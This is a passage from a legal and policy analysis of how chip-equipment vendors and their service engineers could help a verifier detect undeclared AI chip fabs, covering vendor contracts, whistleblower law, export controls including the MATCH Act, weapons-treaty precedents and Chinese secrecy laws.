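| Disclosure required by law | Allowed, but the vendor must notify the customer and give it a chance to object | No stated exception |
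| Law governing service contracts | Depends on the subsidiary. Chinese law for its two mainland Chinese companies, Hong Kong law for sales to China through its Singapore company | California law |
| Limit on damages for a leak | The price the customer paid, at most | None |

Neither document settles who owns the data from a tool. Applied Materials obtains a right to use the data. KLA's definitions are broad enough that a customer might argue that a log of its production is its own business information, while KLA might argue that the log is technical information about a KLA product.

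The exception for disclosure required by law matters most to a verifier. Applied Materials defines "law" to include international laws and the rules and orders of governmental bodies. A reporting duty under a treaty would probably qualify, especially once the vendor's home state had written it into national law, but a verifier's request without legal force would not. The vendor must still notify the customer as soon as reasonably possible, and cooperate if the customer seeks a court order to protect the information. If the information concerned an undeclared fab, that notice would warn the people the verifier was investigating.

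KLA could point to one clause that obliges both sides to obey all applicable laws, and another that excuses a party when a government order makes performance impossible. A court or arbitrator would probably not penalise KLA for obeying a binding order, but KLA would have to argue its case without a clear exception to rely on. KLA's cap on damages does not cover breaches of confidentiality, so a mistake could be expensive.

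KLA's terms also let the owner of confidential information ask the other party in writing to return or destroy it once it is no longer needed for the contract. The other party must certify within 30 days that it has done so. A customer that had finished equipping an undeclared fab could use this clause to have KLA's files about the site destroyed.

Other provisions of Applied Materials' contract would help a verifier. The vendor owns the parts it replaces and normally takes them back, so a worn component could help the verifier check a log. The warranty does not cover faults caused by moving a tool without the vendor, so a customer that secretly moved a new one would risk having to pay for repairs. But neither side may record a remote video session in which a specialist helps with a repair, so a specialist who saw something odd on the screen would have only her memory and notes to rely on.

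### Three disclosures

A vendor might want to tell a verifier three things about a customer's fab without any law requiring it to, as ASML allegedly offered to do for Washington. The posted terms treat each disclosure differently.

A vendor assigns a tool's serial number and knows it before the sale, but the number is of little use without the fab's address. Telling a verifier that a certain etcher stands at a certain address would probably breach Applied Materials' terms, under which both the sales contract and the work done under it are confidential. KLA has a stronger case for disclosure, since the serial number is its own information. But if the customer had made clear that the site was secret, KLA should reasonably have understood that the address was confidential.

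A usage log, which records how much a tool has worked, is harder to disclose. Applied Materials may share machine data only in a form that does not let an outsider identify the customer. It could perhaps tell a verifier that its etchers in a large country had processed 20% more wafers than the year before, but not that one of them was working at an address missing from the state's declaration. The exception for disclosure required by law is in the confidentiality clause, not the one on machine data, so a customer's lawyers could argue that it does not cover machine data. KLA could claim the log as its own information, but it is uncertain whether that claim would succeed.

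An engineer sent to repair one tool might pass a neighbouring production line and count a dozen new etchers from a competitor. Her description of that line might interest a verifier more than anything in the log. Under Applied Materials' terms, what a customer lets an engineer see is confidential only if the customer says so at the time and sends a written summary within 30 days. If the customer skipped either step, the confidentiality clause might not cover her description. KLA's wider definition includes visual information, so it would probably cover what she saw even if the customer gave no notice.

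A fab is likely to make visitors sign a secrecy form at the gate. Applied Materials' terms reject any such document unless it is attached to the company's quotation, even if someone signed it to get into the building. That may protect the company, but the form could still bind an engineer who signed in her own name. Trade-secret law could also protect the layout of the production line, even if the service contract doesn't mention it.

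If ASML's contracts resemble these, the alleged offer would have been hard to carry out lawfully without a government order. But ASML may have agreed to different terms with its Chinese customers, so other vendors' published contracts cannot show whether it was free to make such an offer.

### An exception for a treaty

A treaty could oblige its members to make vendors add an exception to their contracts. No AI treaty contains one, but in plain words it might read:

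> The vendor and its employees may give the verifier any information that the treaty requires or permits. This includes the serial number, location and use of a tool, and anything an employee sees while working that may concern an undeclared fab. They do not need the customer's consent and must not warn the customer if the verifier asks them not to. The customer may not punish them for giving this information or demand the destruction of relevant records. The verifier must keep commercial secrets confidential. This exception overrides every other secrecy promise between the parties, including forms signed at the gate, and continues after the contract ends.

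In Applied Materials' contract, the new wording would have to override the duty to notify the customer and cover machine data as well as confidential information. KLA's contract would need the exception itself, and would have to suspend the duty to destroy records. Both companies would also have to change their employment contracts. Otherwise, an engineer might breach hers by speaking, even if the customer contract allowed it.

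Customers would want limits in return. The verifier does not need chip recipes or discount terms, and could agree to receive only the serial number and address from a service report. A narrow list would also be easier for engineers to follow. A broader instruction, such as to report "anything that may concern an undeclared fab", would let an engineer mention the neighbouring line, but she would have to judge what matters. A vendor's lawyers might prefer her to report only on a standard form.

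Vendors' contracts already include something similar for sanctions. Under Applied Materials' terms, a buyer must do its best to stop others from diverting certain products to Russia or Belarus, and must answer the vendor's questions about compliance within two weeks. If the buyer breaks the European Union's rules, the vendor can end the contract and claim 20% of its value as a penalty. A treaty clause could use the same deadline and penalty, for example when a customer refuses to confirm where a tool is. But the sanctions clause gives information to the vendor, and giving it to an outside inspector would intrude more on customers.

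Even well-drafted wording could not make a disclosure legal everywhere, because the parties can waive their promises to each other but not the host state's secrecy laws. If Chinese law governed the contract, a Chinese court or an arbitrator applying that law might refuse to enforce the exception.

### When an employee may break a promise of silence

An engineer may want to talk when her employer does not. American and European laws sometimes protect people who disclose secrets to expose wrongdoing, but they differ on whom those people may tell.

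The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal or state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act also covers secrets in a court filing made under seal. An inspector from an international body or a foreign government is not an American official, so a direct report to one would not fit the main exception. An engineer would be safer telling an American agency, which could pass the information to the verifier if the treaty and national law allowed it.

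The engineer would also need to suspect that someone had broken a law. A state that hides a fab from a verifier breaks the treaty, but not necessarily an American statute. She would have a clearer case if she thought her employer had serviced the fab without a required licence.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, may be more generous. It requires national courts to reject a claim against a person who disclosed a secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided that she was acting to protect the general public interest. It does not limit this protection to disclosures to European authorities, so a report to an international verifier might qualify. But few engineers would want to be the first to test this in court, where they would have to show that the undeclared fab was wrongdoing of the relevant kind and that telling the verifier served the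 public interest.

Protection against dismissal is narrower. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees who report breaches in listed areas of EU law and have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. They must normally report inside the company, to an authority their country has designated, or to an EU body. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no proper action. An employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights. But an engineer who went straight to the verifier could not count on the directive's protection unless a government had designated the verifier as a competent authority and brought the treaty's rules within the directive's scope.

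A treaty could close most of these gaps if each member state named the verifier as a permitted recipient and banned retaliation against people who reported to it. This would help a Dutch or American engineer at home, but do little for a local hire in a host state that was itself hiding the fab.

### Would customers stop trusting their vendors?

Vendors would object most strongly on commercial grounds. A chipmaker lets foreign engineers into its most secret rooms because it expects them to keep quiet, and 3DTested suggests that customers who feared for their secrets might look for other suppliers. According to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026), China accounted for roughly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, which would be almost 11 billion euros. The figure is not evidence of how customers reacted to the alleged offer, because the book appeared only that November.

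Supporters of a treaty could reply that the duty to report would bind every vendor. A chipmaker could punish ASML for reporting on it by buying elsewhere, but switching would gain it nothing if ASML's competitors had to report the same facts. An honest customer would also lose little, since it would already have declared the fab to the verifier. And the customer would know exactly what its vendor passed on, unlike under the arrangement that ASML allegedly proposed.

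This reply works best where the treaty covers all the realistic suppliers. ASML has no commercial competitor in EUV scanners, but for other tools the treaty would need several more countries. In a 2026 Tweede Kamer document, the Dutch government mentions chip-equipment makers in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and other European countries. If Japan stayed out, a customer could buy etchers from Tokyo Electron instead of Applied Materials and avoid one set of reports.

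A treaty that left out some vendors could still help detect a fab. Suppose a fab depends on ten vendors, nine of them inside the treaty. Replacing one of the nine with an outside competitor would cost that vendor a sale, but the other eight would still have to report the site. The fab would have to replace all nine to avoid being reported. The gap could still be quite unfair to the vendor whose product was easiest to replace.

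China is a harder case. If it joined the treaty, its toolmakers would have the same duty on paper as ASML or KLA. But China would be both their home state and the host state for any fab they serviced there, and it might discourage them from reporting one it wanted to hide. Chinese chipmakers could then have a reason to prefer domestic tools even when foreign ones were better. The reported EUV prototype in Shenzhen suggests that they might eventually not need ASML even for the finest layers.

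Customers could also keep foreign tools and use less foreign service. They might train their own staff, hire former vendor employees or disconnect remote diagnostics. Van der Lugt points out that if ASML withholds spare parts, customers can often find them on the secondary market. Placing an equal duty on all vendors would not prevent this, because they would all lose business to dealers and in-house repair teams. The treaty would have to bind those dealers as well.

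Vendors would probably lose the least business under the least intrusive duty. A customer that has already declared its address to a verifier has little reason to change vendors because ASML confirms it, but much more reason if every visiting engineer may describe the production line next door. Governments might therefore make vendors report serial numbers and addresses routinely, and ask engineers about neighbouring tools only in interviews after something has looked wrong.

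## Export rules that already govern where service engineers may work

A treaty that made vendors report on fabs would depend on the vendors' home governments, because they can give vendors orders and a verifier cannot. These governments already regulate service work through export controls. The United States restricts what vendors may send to an advanced Chinese fab and what Americans may do there. The Netherlands and Japan require export licenses for parts, software and technical knowledge that engineers need. These rules are meant to stop or limit service work, whereas a verifier would want someone to describe it.

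### The American rule on "US persons"

Export law usually regulates goods, but in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, added a rule that restricts people's work. The rule required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if every item involved was foreign.

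The term "US person" covers American citizens, permanent residents, people with asylum or refugee status in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. It also covers anyone physically in the country. A Dutch specialist advising a Chinese fab by telephone would be a US person while she was in Arizona, but not after she flew home.

BIS required a licence to deliver items to an advanced fab, to help somebody else deliver them, or to service them. It counted a fab as advanced if it made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or finer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. A service engineer can often only infer what a fab makes. But in American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so she could not safely ignore the clues. Vendors therefore had a strong reason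 to ask customers what each fab made, which a verifier would also want to know.

The restriction on people took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS announced it. According to press reports at the time, KLA and Lam Research suspended support at the Chinese memory maker YMTC and withdrew staff stationed there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China until it had worked out which fabs the rule covered. A home state can evidently get foreign engineers out of a fab within days, but nobody seems to have asked the departing engineers what they had seen.

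BIS narrowed the rule a year later. It exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake. American vendors were still bound as companies, so their staff gained little. But an American employed by ASML could again service a foreign-made scanner in an advanced Chinese fab without needing a licence under this rule.

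ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American controls on chipmaking tools have not changed substantively since December 2024. It explains that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam may not service tools in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The best current witnesses to these fabs therefore probably work for Dutch and Japanese companies. An American vendor's engineer who left such a fab in October 2022 could describe it only as it was four years ago.

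### Dutch and Japanese licences

Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required a licence to export certain advanced chipmaking tools outside the European Union, including some immersion DUV scanners. The controls also cover specially designed parts, and software and technology for using the tools. Under the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses), "use" includes installation, maintenance, repair and refurbishing. An engineer who sent a controlled repair procedure to a colleague in China might therefore need a licence even if no machine or part crossed a border.

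In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by amuse on X, treats the transfer as proof that negotiation can align allied rules without a new law. The transfer also matters to a verifier because applications identifying Chinese buyers would now go to Dutch officials instead of American ones.

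The Dutch rules have no close equivalent of the US-persons rule. An engineer who replaced a worn part from the customer's own stock, using only general skill, might not export anything that needed a licence. The EU regulation does control "technical assistance", which includes repair and maintenance, but mainly where it could serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. It applies to people and companies resident or established in the EU, rather than to Dutch citizens wherever they live.

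Japan, like the Netherlands, controls what a service engineer brings or explains rather than her presence in the fab. In July 2023 it began requiring licences to export 23 categories of chipmaking equipment. The rules do not name China, but exporters need individual licences for most destinations outside a group of trusted countries. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act also controls transfers of the related technology, so a Tokyo Electron engineer may need permission to pass on certain technical instructions.

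### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would push allies to match American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two restrictions in the bill: one on exports of selected equipment to any buyer in China, and another on sales and services to particular Chinese chipmakers. If allies did not adopt equivalent controls by a deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

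The legal basis for this would be American content. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version offered in committee in April, covers foreign items with any controlled American content. It also covers foreign items containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, and few modern tools could avoid both tests.

"Servicing" is just as broad. It includes installation, repair, fault diagnosis, training, software updates and advice on a customer's process, whether the engineer works in the fab or remotely. A licence refusal could therefore end remote diagnostics as well as visits. It is less clear whether a vendor would need a licence to receive a tool's data without acting on them.

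The versions differ on how long allies would have and what would happen to service work. The original texts are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Servicing at restricted Chinese fabs |
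|---|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |
| Senate bill as introduced | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |
| House substitute | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required, with no policy of refusal in the operative clause |

The last difference matters because a government that may approve a visit can also attach conditions to it. But the substitute is not entirely clear about how servicing applications would be judged. It would require officials to certify in an annual report that exports to restricted fabs face a presumption of denial, and that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". The "same standard" could mean that servicing also faces a presumption of denial, or only that American and allied officials judge applications alike.

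All three versions exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, unless another part of the definition covers them. Vendors' engineers could therefore keep visiting a South Korean company's established memory plant, for example. They would learn something there about the local supply of parts and staff, but little about a fab that China wanted to hide.

By July the MATCH Act and two other chip bills were in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to the move. In early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves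 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that vendors would need American permission to service restricted tools but would no longer face an outright ban.

The Act is not yet law, because Congress has neither published nor passed the final package. The deadline is also uncertain, as many accounts still give 150 days, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives allies eight months, which fits the House substitute.

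### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may do with Dutch machines. It told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It would rather judge licences case by case and coordinate controls voluntarily, according to IO+. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

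Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, wants allies to coordinate controls rather than have them imposed. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, warned that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered.

ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, or almost 5 billion euros on 2025 sales. Estimates of the service income at risk are usually only 1 billion to 1.5 billion dollars, so his figure presumably includes lost sales to customers who would stop buying machines they could not maintain. Under a licensing rule, the loss would depend on how many applications Washington approved.

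Supporters of the Act reply that the allies share the danger. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually displace ASML. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports ending service because DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them.

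This dispute is relevant to an AI treaty, although the Act does not concern one. The Dutch government might accept a duty to report that it had negotiated and written into Dutch law, but it would probably object if the United States imposed the same duty through a rule about American components, as it objects to the servicing clause.

### From a licence to a report

To get a licence for a repair, a vendor would normally have to tell officials which customer and machine the work involved, and probably where the machine was. If the rule covered every site in China, officials could use these applications to compile a register of service work without questioning any engineers.

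The House substitute comes close to this for some tools. Its "countrywide controls" require a licence to service specified equipment anywhere in China, with an exemption for foreign-owned fabs. The requirement might not cover machines that arrived before the controls, because the operative clause refers to equipment "exported or re-exported" from allied countries. A separate clause on restricted fabs clearly covers tools already on site, but it can be applied only if somebody knows that the fab is restricted.

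Requiring permission for each visit could create a lot of paperwork. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China. If each needed one visit a month, a rate assumed here for illustration, vendors would have to request permission for more than 3,600 visits a year. It would be more sensible for BIS to issue a licence for a year's work and require a short report after each visit, giving the date, address and serial number.

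Export authorities have attached similar conditions to other permissions. Under the American programme for validated end users, selected foreign companies could receive controlled goods without a licence for every shipment if they kept records, submitted reports and agreed to let American officials visit. A treaty could likewise permit service only at fabs whose owners accepted such terms. But if the customer gave a false purpose and the engineer did not notice, the report might still contain a lie, as the export papers for the Leningrad milling machines did.

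American rules also generally require exporters to keep relevant documents for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The EU regulation has a similar five-year rule for export records, but it may not cover every visit that involved no controlled export. A vendor could lawfully destroy an old travel file before a verifier suspected anything, so a treaty would probably need a longer retention period and an explicit list of the service records to keep.

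The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department not only to ask for documents but also to subpoena people and question them under oath. These powers exist to enforce American export law, however. If officials suspected that an engineer had serviced a fab without a required licence, they could question her about it. They would have a weaker claim if her work was legal and they only wanted to know whether China had declared the fab to an international body.

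Confidentiality is another obstacle. The same Act bars public disclosure of information from licence applications unless the Commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The secretary might be able to approve a transfer to a verifier, but if each transfer needed approval, the verifier would depend on one government's choices. A statute implementing the treaty could instead name the verifier as a recipient and list the facts it would get.

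The House substitute contains a small step in that direction. It would require American officials to list Chinese facilities that make advanced chips each year, and to create a way for companies and the public to share information confidentially. A vendor could use that channel to report a fab missing from the list. But disclosure would be voluntary, and the vendor would be reporting to the government that decides whether to restrict its business.

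### Company declarations under two weapons treaties

Governments have solved some of these problems for chemicals and nuclear equipment by turning a promise between states into duties for companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges each member to pass the laws needed to carry it out. In the United States, chemical companies whose activities exceed certain thresholds send declarations to BIS. For example, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals must generally declare that production. BIS contributes the companies' declarations to the national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate. Companies must also keep records and accept inspections, and an American official can seek a warrant if the owner refuses entry.

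These duties mainly cover a company's own plants. A chemical manufacturer declares what it makes in Texas, whereas a vendor under an AI treaty would report what it saw in another company's fab in China. Declarations of international trade are a closer model, because officials can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

Nuclear rules fit even better. After inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to give them more information. A state that has accepted such a protocol must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment to the agency every quarter, including "the identity, quantity, location of intended use in the receiving State" and the date. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporting state reported.

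The same sentence could cover scanners with few changes. ASML would report the model, serial number and delivery address to Dutch officials, who would pass them to the verifier. The state receiving the scanner would have to confirm delivery. However, the nuclear reporting duty ends with the export, so a chip treaty would have to add reports of later moves and service visits. A treaty based on the notices once required for sales to Iraq would need the same additions.

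The nuclear system also depends on national laws. American companies report relevant activities to federal agencies, which prepare the country's declaration. The United States kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance, and a treaty on AI chips might have to offer a similar exception. If every major state could use it to hide a military fab, the companies' reports would be accurate but the declarations would be incomplete.

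Both systems show that a home state can require routine disclosure without suspecting a crime. Neither is a precedent for making a travelling repair engineer inform on a foreign customer in person. That would impose a duty to testify on top of the duty to file company forms, and the law treats these duties quite differently.

### When an engineer could refuse to answer

Suppose an engineer repaired a scanner in an undeclared fab without the required licence. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets her refuse to give evidence that might incriminate her. Prosecutors can compel her to testify by giving her immunity, but they then cannot use her testimony, or evidence derived from it, to prosecute her for anything except lying.

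Immunity would not protect an American engineer from a Chinese court. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man could not refuse to answer questions about his wartime activities solely because he feared prosecution abroad. The engineer could therefore face an order to describe a Chinese fab even if her answer broke Chinese secrecy law. If she told the truth, she could probably never return safely to her job there.

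In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a businessman's trial was unfair because prosecutors used answers that British inspectors had legally compelled him to give. A Dutch law implementing the treaty could therefore require engineers to answer questions for verification, but would need to keep their answers out of any criminal case against them. A verifier might accept that limit, since it wants to find the fab rather than convict the engineer who worked there.

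Companies have less protection against self-incrimination than individuals do. American courts do not give corporations the Fifth Amendment privilege, so a corporation generally has to produce its business records even when they incriminate it. In *Orkem* (1989), EU judges held that competition officials could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit a breach. Service reports would therefore usually be easier to obtain than an engineer's explanation of them.

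Data protection law would also affect the form of the reports. A list of which engineer visited which city is personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor may process it to meet a legal obligation in EU or member-state law, but a foreign authority's order does not by itself create such an obligation. A treaty with a Dutch implementing law could. Even then, a routine report could give only the tool, place and date, and the engineer's name could be withheld until the verifier had a reason to interview her.

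An employer can instruct its staff to complete service reports accurately, but it is harder to turn someone who took the job to repair machines into a willing witness for inspectors. A Dutch works council (a body of elected employees) might claim a say over a system that tracked staff, and an engineer could resign rather than take part. A treaty could require a vendor to make its engineers available and forbid it to punish them for speaking, but it could hardly require the vendor to make them remember what they saw.

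### One fab, two engineers and a Dutch vendor

In this hypothetical case, a Chinese fab makes advanced chips but does not appear in China's declaration. A Dutch vendor supplied the fab with an immersion scanner. The vendor's Shanghai subsidiary employs a Chinese citizen who services the machine every week. An American citizen who lives in Eindhoven and works for the Dutch parent company has spent two days at the fab fixing a difficult fault. The table shows roughly what each state could order today, before any treaty law exists.

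| State | Dutch vendor | American engineer | Chinese local hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Refuse or attach conditions to export licences, and inspect export records | Control certain technical assistance, and summon her as a witness in Dutch proceedings while she lives there | Almost nothing directly while she stays in China |
| United States | Restrict American parts and technology, and demand records from American subsidiaries | Summon her home to testify in some court proceedings. The current US-persons rule exempts this work because her employer is Dutch | Penalise some dealings in American goods, but hardly make her appear |
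| China | Regulate the subsidiary and its records in China | Question or restrict her while she is in China | Question her, forbid disclosure and punish disobedience |

A federal court can summon an American citizen from abroad, such as an engineer working in Eindhoven, if her testimony is necessary in the interest of justice. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this power in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). A lower court had fined the witness 60,000 dollars after he stayed in France and ignored two subpoenas for trials over the Teapot Dome oil scandal.

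This power serves proceedings in an American court and would not by itself let a verifier order the engineer to an interview in Vienna or The Hague. Congress could create a comparable duty under a treaty, but that duty would apply to her because she is American, not because her employer is Dutch. Compelling a Dutch colleague who worked beside her in the fab would require a separate order from the Netherlands.

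The Dutch government can't make the Chinese engineer testify by threatening her employer's parent company, and the parent may not be able to lawfully instruct her to testify if Chinese law forbids it. Dutch authorities might be able to question her if she travelled to Veldhoven for training. But she would then go home to the state whose secret she had disclosed, so a verifier that cared about its witnesses would hesitate to question her there.

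Her paperwork can cross borders more easily. If the subsidiary sent her service report to Veldhoven before anyone suspected a violation, the Dutch government could seek the copy there without contacting her. The report might give the scanner's serial number, the fab's address and the hours the machine had run. The American engineer could then confirm that the scanner was in the building during her visit.

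Together these would be good evidence of an undeclared fab, although neither would show what chips it made. China could still argue that the report was false or that the American had misunderstood where she was. A second vendor's records for an etcher at the same address would make that much harder to argue. The verifier might never need to reveal that the first report came from a local hire, though the fab's managers could probably guess.

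### Stopping service or keeping witnesses

A government that pulls foreign service engineers out of a fab makes the fab harder to run, but it also loses what the engineers could see there. The American withdrawal of October 2022 already had both effects for American vendors. If the MATCH Act led to refusals for ASML and Tokyo Electron as well, a verifier would be left with old service reports, former employees' memories and whatever intelligence agencies would share.

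A pseudonymous lithography specialist, Lithos Graphein, told The Economist that ending ASML's service would probably hand its tools to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that aims to make lithography machines. Graphein said the company could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. The same engineers might then work on the same scanners but send their reports to a Chinese employer instead of ASML.

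Supporters of denial reasonably answer that preventing illegal production is worth more than witnessing it. British officials kept their sources at Matrix Churchill while its machines went to Iraq. If refusing service would soon stop a hidden fab, a verifier should not keep the fab running to watch it. How soon it would stop depends on how quickly the tools fail and whether the host state can repair them itself. If Chinese engineers could keep the fab running for years, refusal would remove the foreign witnesses long before it stopped chip production.

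A treaty might reduce the conflict by allowing vendors to service declared fabs and forbidding them to service any others. This would give a state a practical reason to declare a fab, whereas a blanket refusal treats declared and hidden fabs alike. If a customer requested help at an undeclared address, the vendor would decline and report the request, which would give the verifier a lead even though no engineer had entered the building.

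The state could respond by ordering extra parts through the declared fab, learning repairs from the engineers who visit it, and sending its own staff to maintain the hidden site. Besides matching parts orders to service reports, vendors might sometimes have to replace a part themselves instead of shipping it. If an engineer kept finding that new pumps had vanished from a declared fab, the verifier would have a reason to look for a second site, even if the engineer knew nothing of one.

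If the American licensing rule survives in its softer form, Washington and its allies could test part of this arrangement before any treaty exists. They could approve safety repairs at selected fabs on condition that the vendor later reports which machine was repaired and where. Chinese customers would probably see this as surveillance for a rival government and might refuse the visits. An international body would have a stronger case for collecting these reports if it received them for American, Dutch and Chinese fabs alike.

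If governments do end service, the length of notice still matters. The five days' notice in 2022 left vendors little time to do more than identify their American staff and get them out. A period of 150 or 240 days would be enough to copy service histories, check serial numbers and interview departing engineers, if the law allowed it. It would also give Chinese fabs time to stockpile parts, and a government would have to decide whether the fuller record was worth that.

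## How a host state could exclude or silence service engineers

Even if foreign governments don't call their engineers home, a host state with a fab to hide can keep them out of sensitive rooms, manage without them, or make them afraid to talk. China is the best-documented example, because its laws are public and many outsiders follow its chip industry. None of the Chinese laws described here mentions a verifier under an AI treaty, so we can only infer how officials would apply them to one.

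### What Chinese law forbids an engineer to tell

China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. Under Article 4, a person can commit espionage without dealing with a spy agency, by illegally giving a foreign organisation or individual state secrets, intelligence, or other documents and data that bear on national security or interests. The law does not define those interests, so officials would have wide discretion over an engineer who told a verifier where an undeclared fab was.

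An act that falls short of a crime can bring a warning, a fine or up to 15 days in detention. Officials can also deport a foreigner and bar her from returning for ten years. Under the Criminal Law, giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, or life imprisonment or death in the gravest cases. State security officers can stop a suspect from leaving the country. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (official English text, China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms, internet and delivery companies to support espionage investigations, so a local hire should assume that investigators could find out whom she had called.

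China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers economic and scientific matters as well as military ones, and an outsider may not know what officials have classified. Xue Feng, an American geologist, arranged for his employer, the information company IHS, to buy a database on Chinese oil wells. Security officers detained him in 2007, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. His supporters said that the database had been on sale commercially and that the authorities had classified it only afterwards. A service engineer might likewise disclose a fab's address and only then learn that it was secret.

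Prosecutors might not need a state secret to bring charges. Since 2021 it has been a crime to illegally provide commercial secrets to foreigners, with a sentence of up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The layout of a production line would probably count as a commercial secret, but a bare street address might not.

Records come under a separate rule, Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), which bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. A company that does so faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the company's maximum fine rises to 5 million yuan, and the staff directly responsible face fines of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly 60,000 euros).

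Lawyers could argue over whether an international verifier is a law-enforcement body. The law also defines data as recorded information, so it covers a service report on a laptop in Shanghai more clearly than an engineer's memory of the same visit. A copy that had reached the vendor's headquarters would be easier to obtain, provided it had left China lawfully. The law has separate rules for exporting "important data", and officials might well put a fab's production records in that category.

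Article 36 does allow for a treaty, since it requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the agreements China has joined. But unless the treaty gave standing approval, the verifier would have to ask the Chinese government for the records of a fab that the government was hiding.

### The decrees of April 2026

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees. According to IO+, they threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The decrees' wording is broader than that and could also apply to a vendor obeying a treaty.

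Article 15 of Decree 834, in the translation attached to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, covers foreign companies and individuals who interrupt normal transactions with Chinese customers and so cause or threaten substantial harm to China's supply chains. Officials may question those involved and copy their documents. The State Council can then restrict their trade with China and their investment there. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) also lists visa suspensions among the possible countermeasures. If a treaty required vendors to refuse service at undeclared addresses, Chinese officials could investigate a vendor that complied, and might also copy the files that showed what its engineers had reported.

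Article 13 lets officials act against information-gathering about supply chains in China only when it breaks some other Chinese law, though Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, reads it more broadly as a ban on doing such work without authorisation. An ordinary service report should therefore be safe, but there are many other laws officials could invoke. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, about 1.5 million dollars for carrying out surveys without approval. The authorities had already detained five of its Chinese employees, and did not release them until March 2025.

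In June China's commerce ministry published rules for investigations under Decree 834. According to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, the rules allow Chinese officials to conduct on-site inquiries in other countries. A foreign government can object, but CISTEC warns that the ministry might treat an objection as a failure to cooperate and find sooner that China had suffered harm. China thus claims access abroad close to what a verifier would want in China.

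Decree 835 targets foreign states that apply their laws beyond their borders in ways China considers improper. Article 6, in the bilingual version of Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out such foreign measures. Chinese citizens can apply to the government for an exemption. If a Dutch law ordered a locally hired Chinese engineer to describe a fab and China had judged the order improper, she would have to tell her own government before she answered.

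*中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026) lists the penalties for foreigners who promote or take part in what China considers improper extraterritorial measures, including refusal of entry, deportation, loss of the right to work or live in China, and frozen assets. Their names go on a new "malicious entity list". Officials can also forbid anyone in China to send data to a company on the list, which would end remote diagnostics. CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) says exporters need to watch closely how the list is used.

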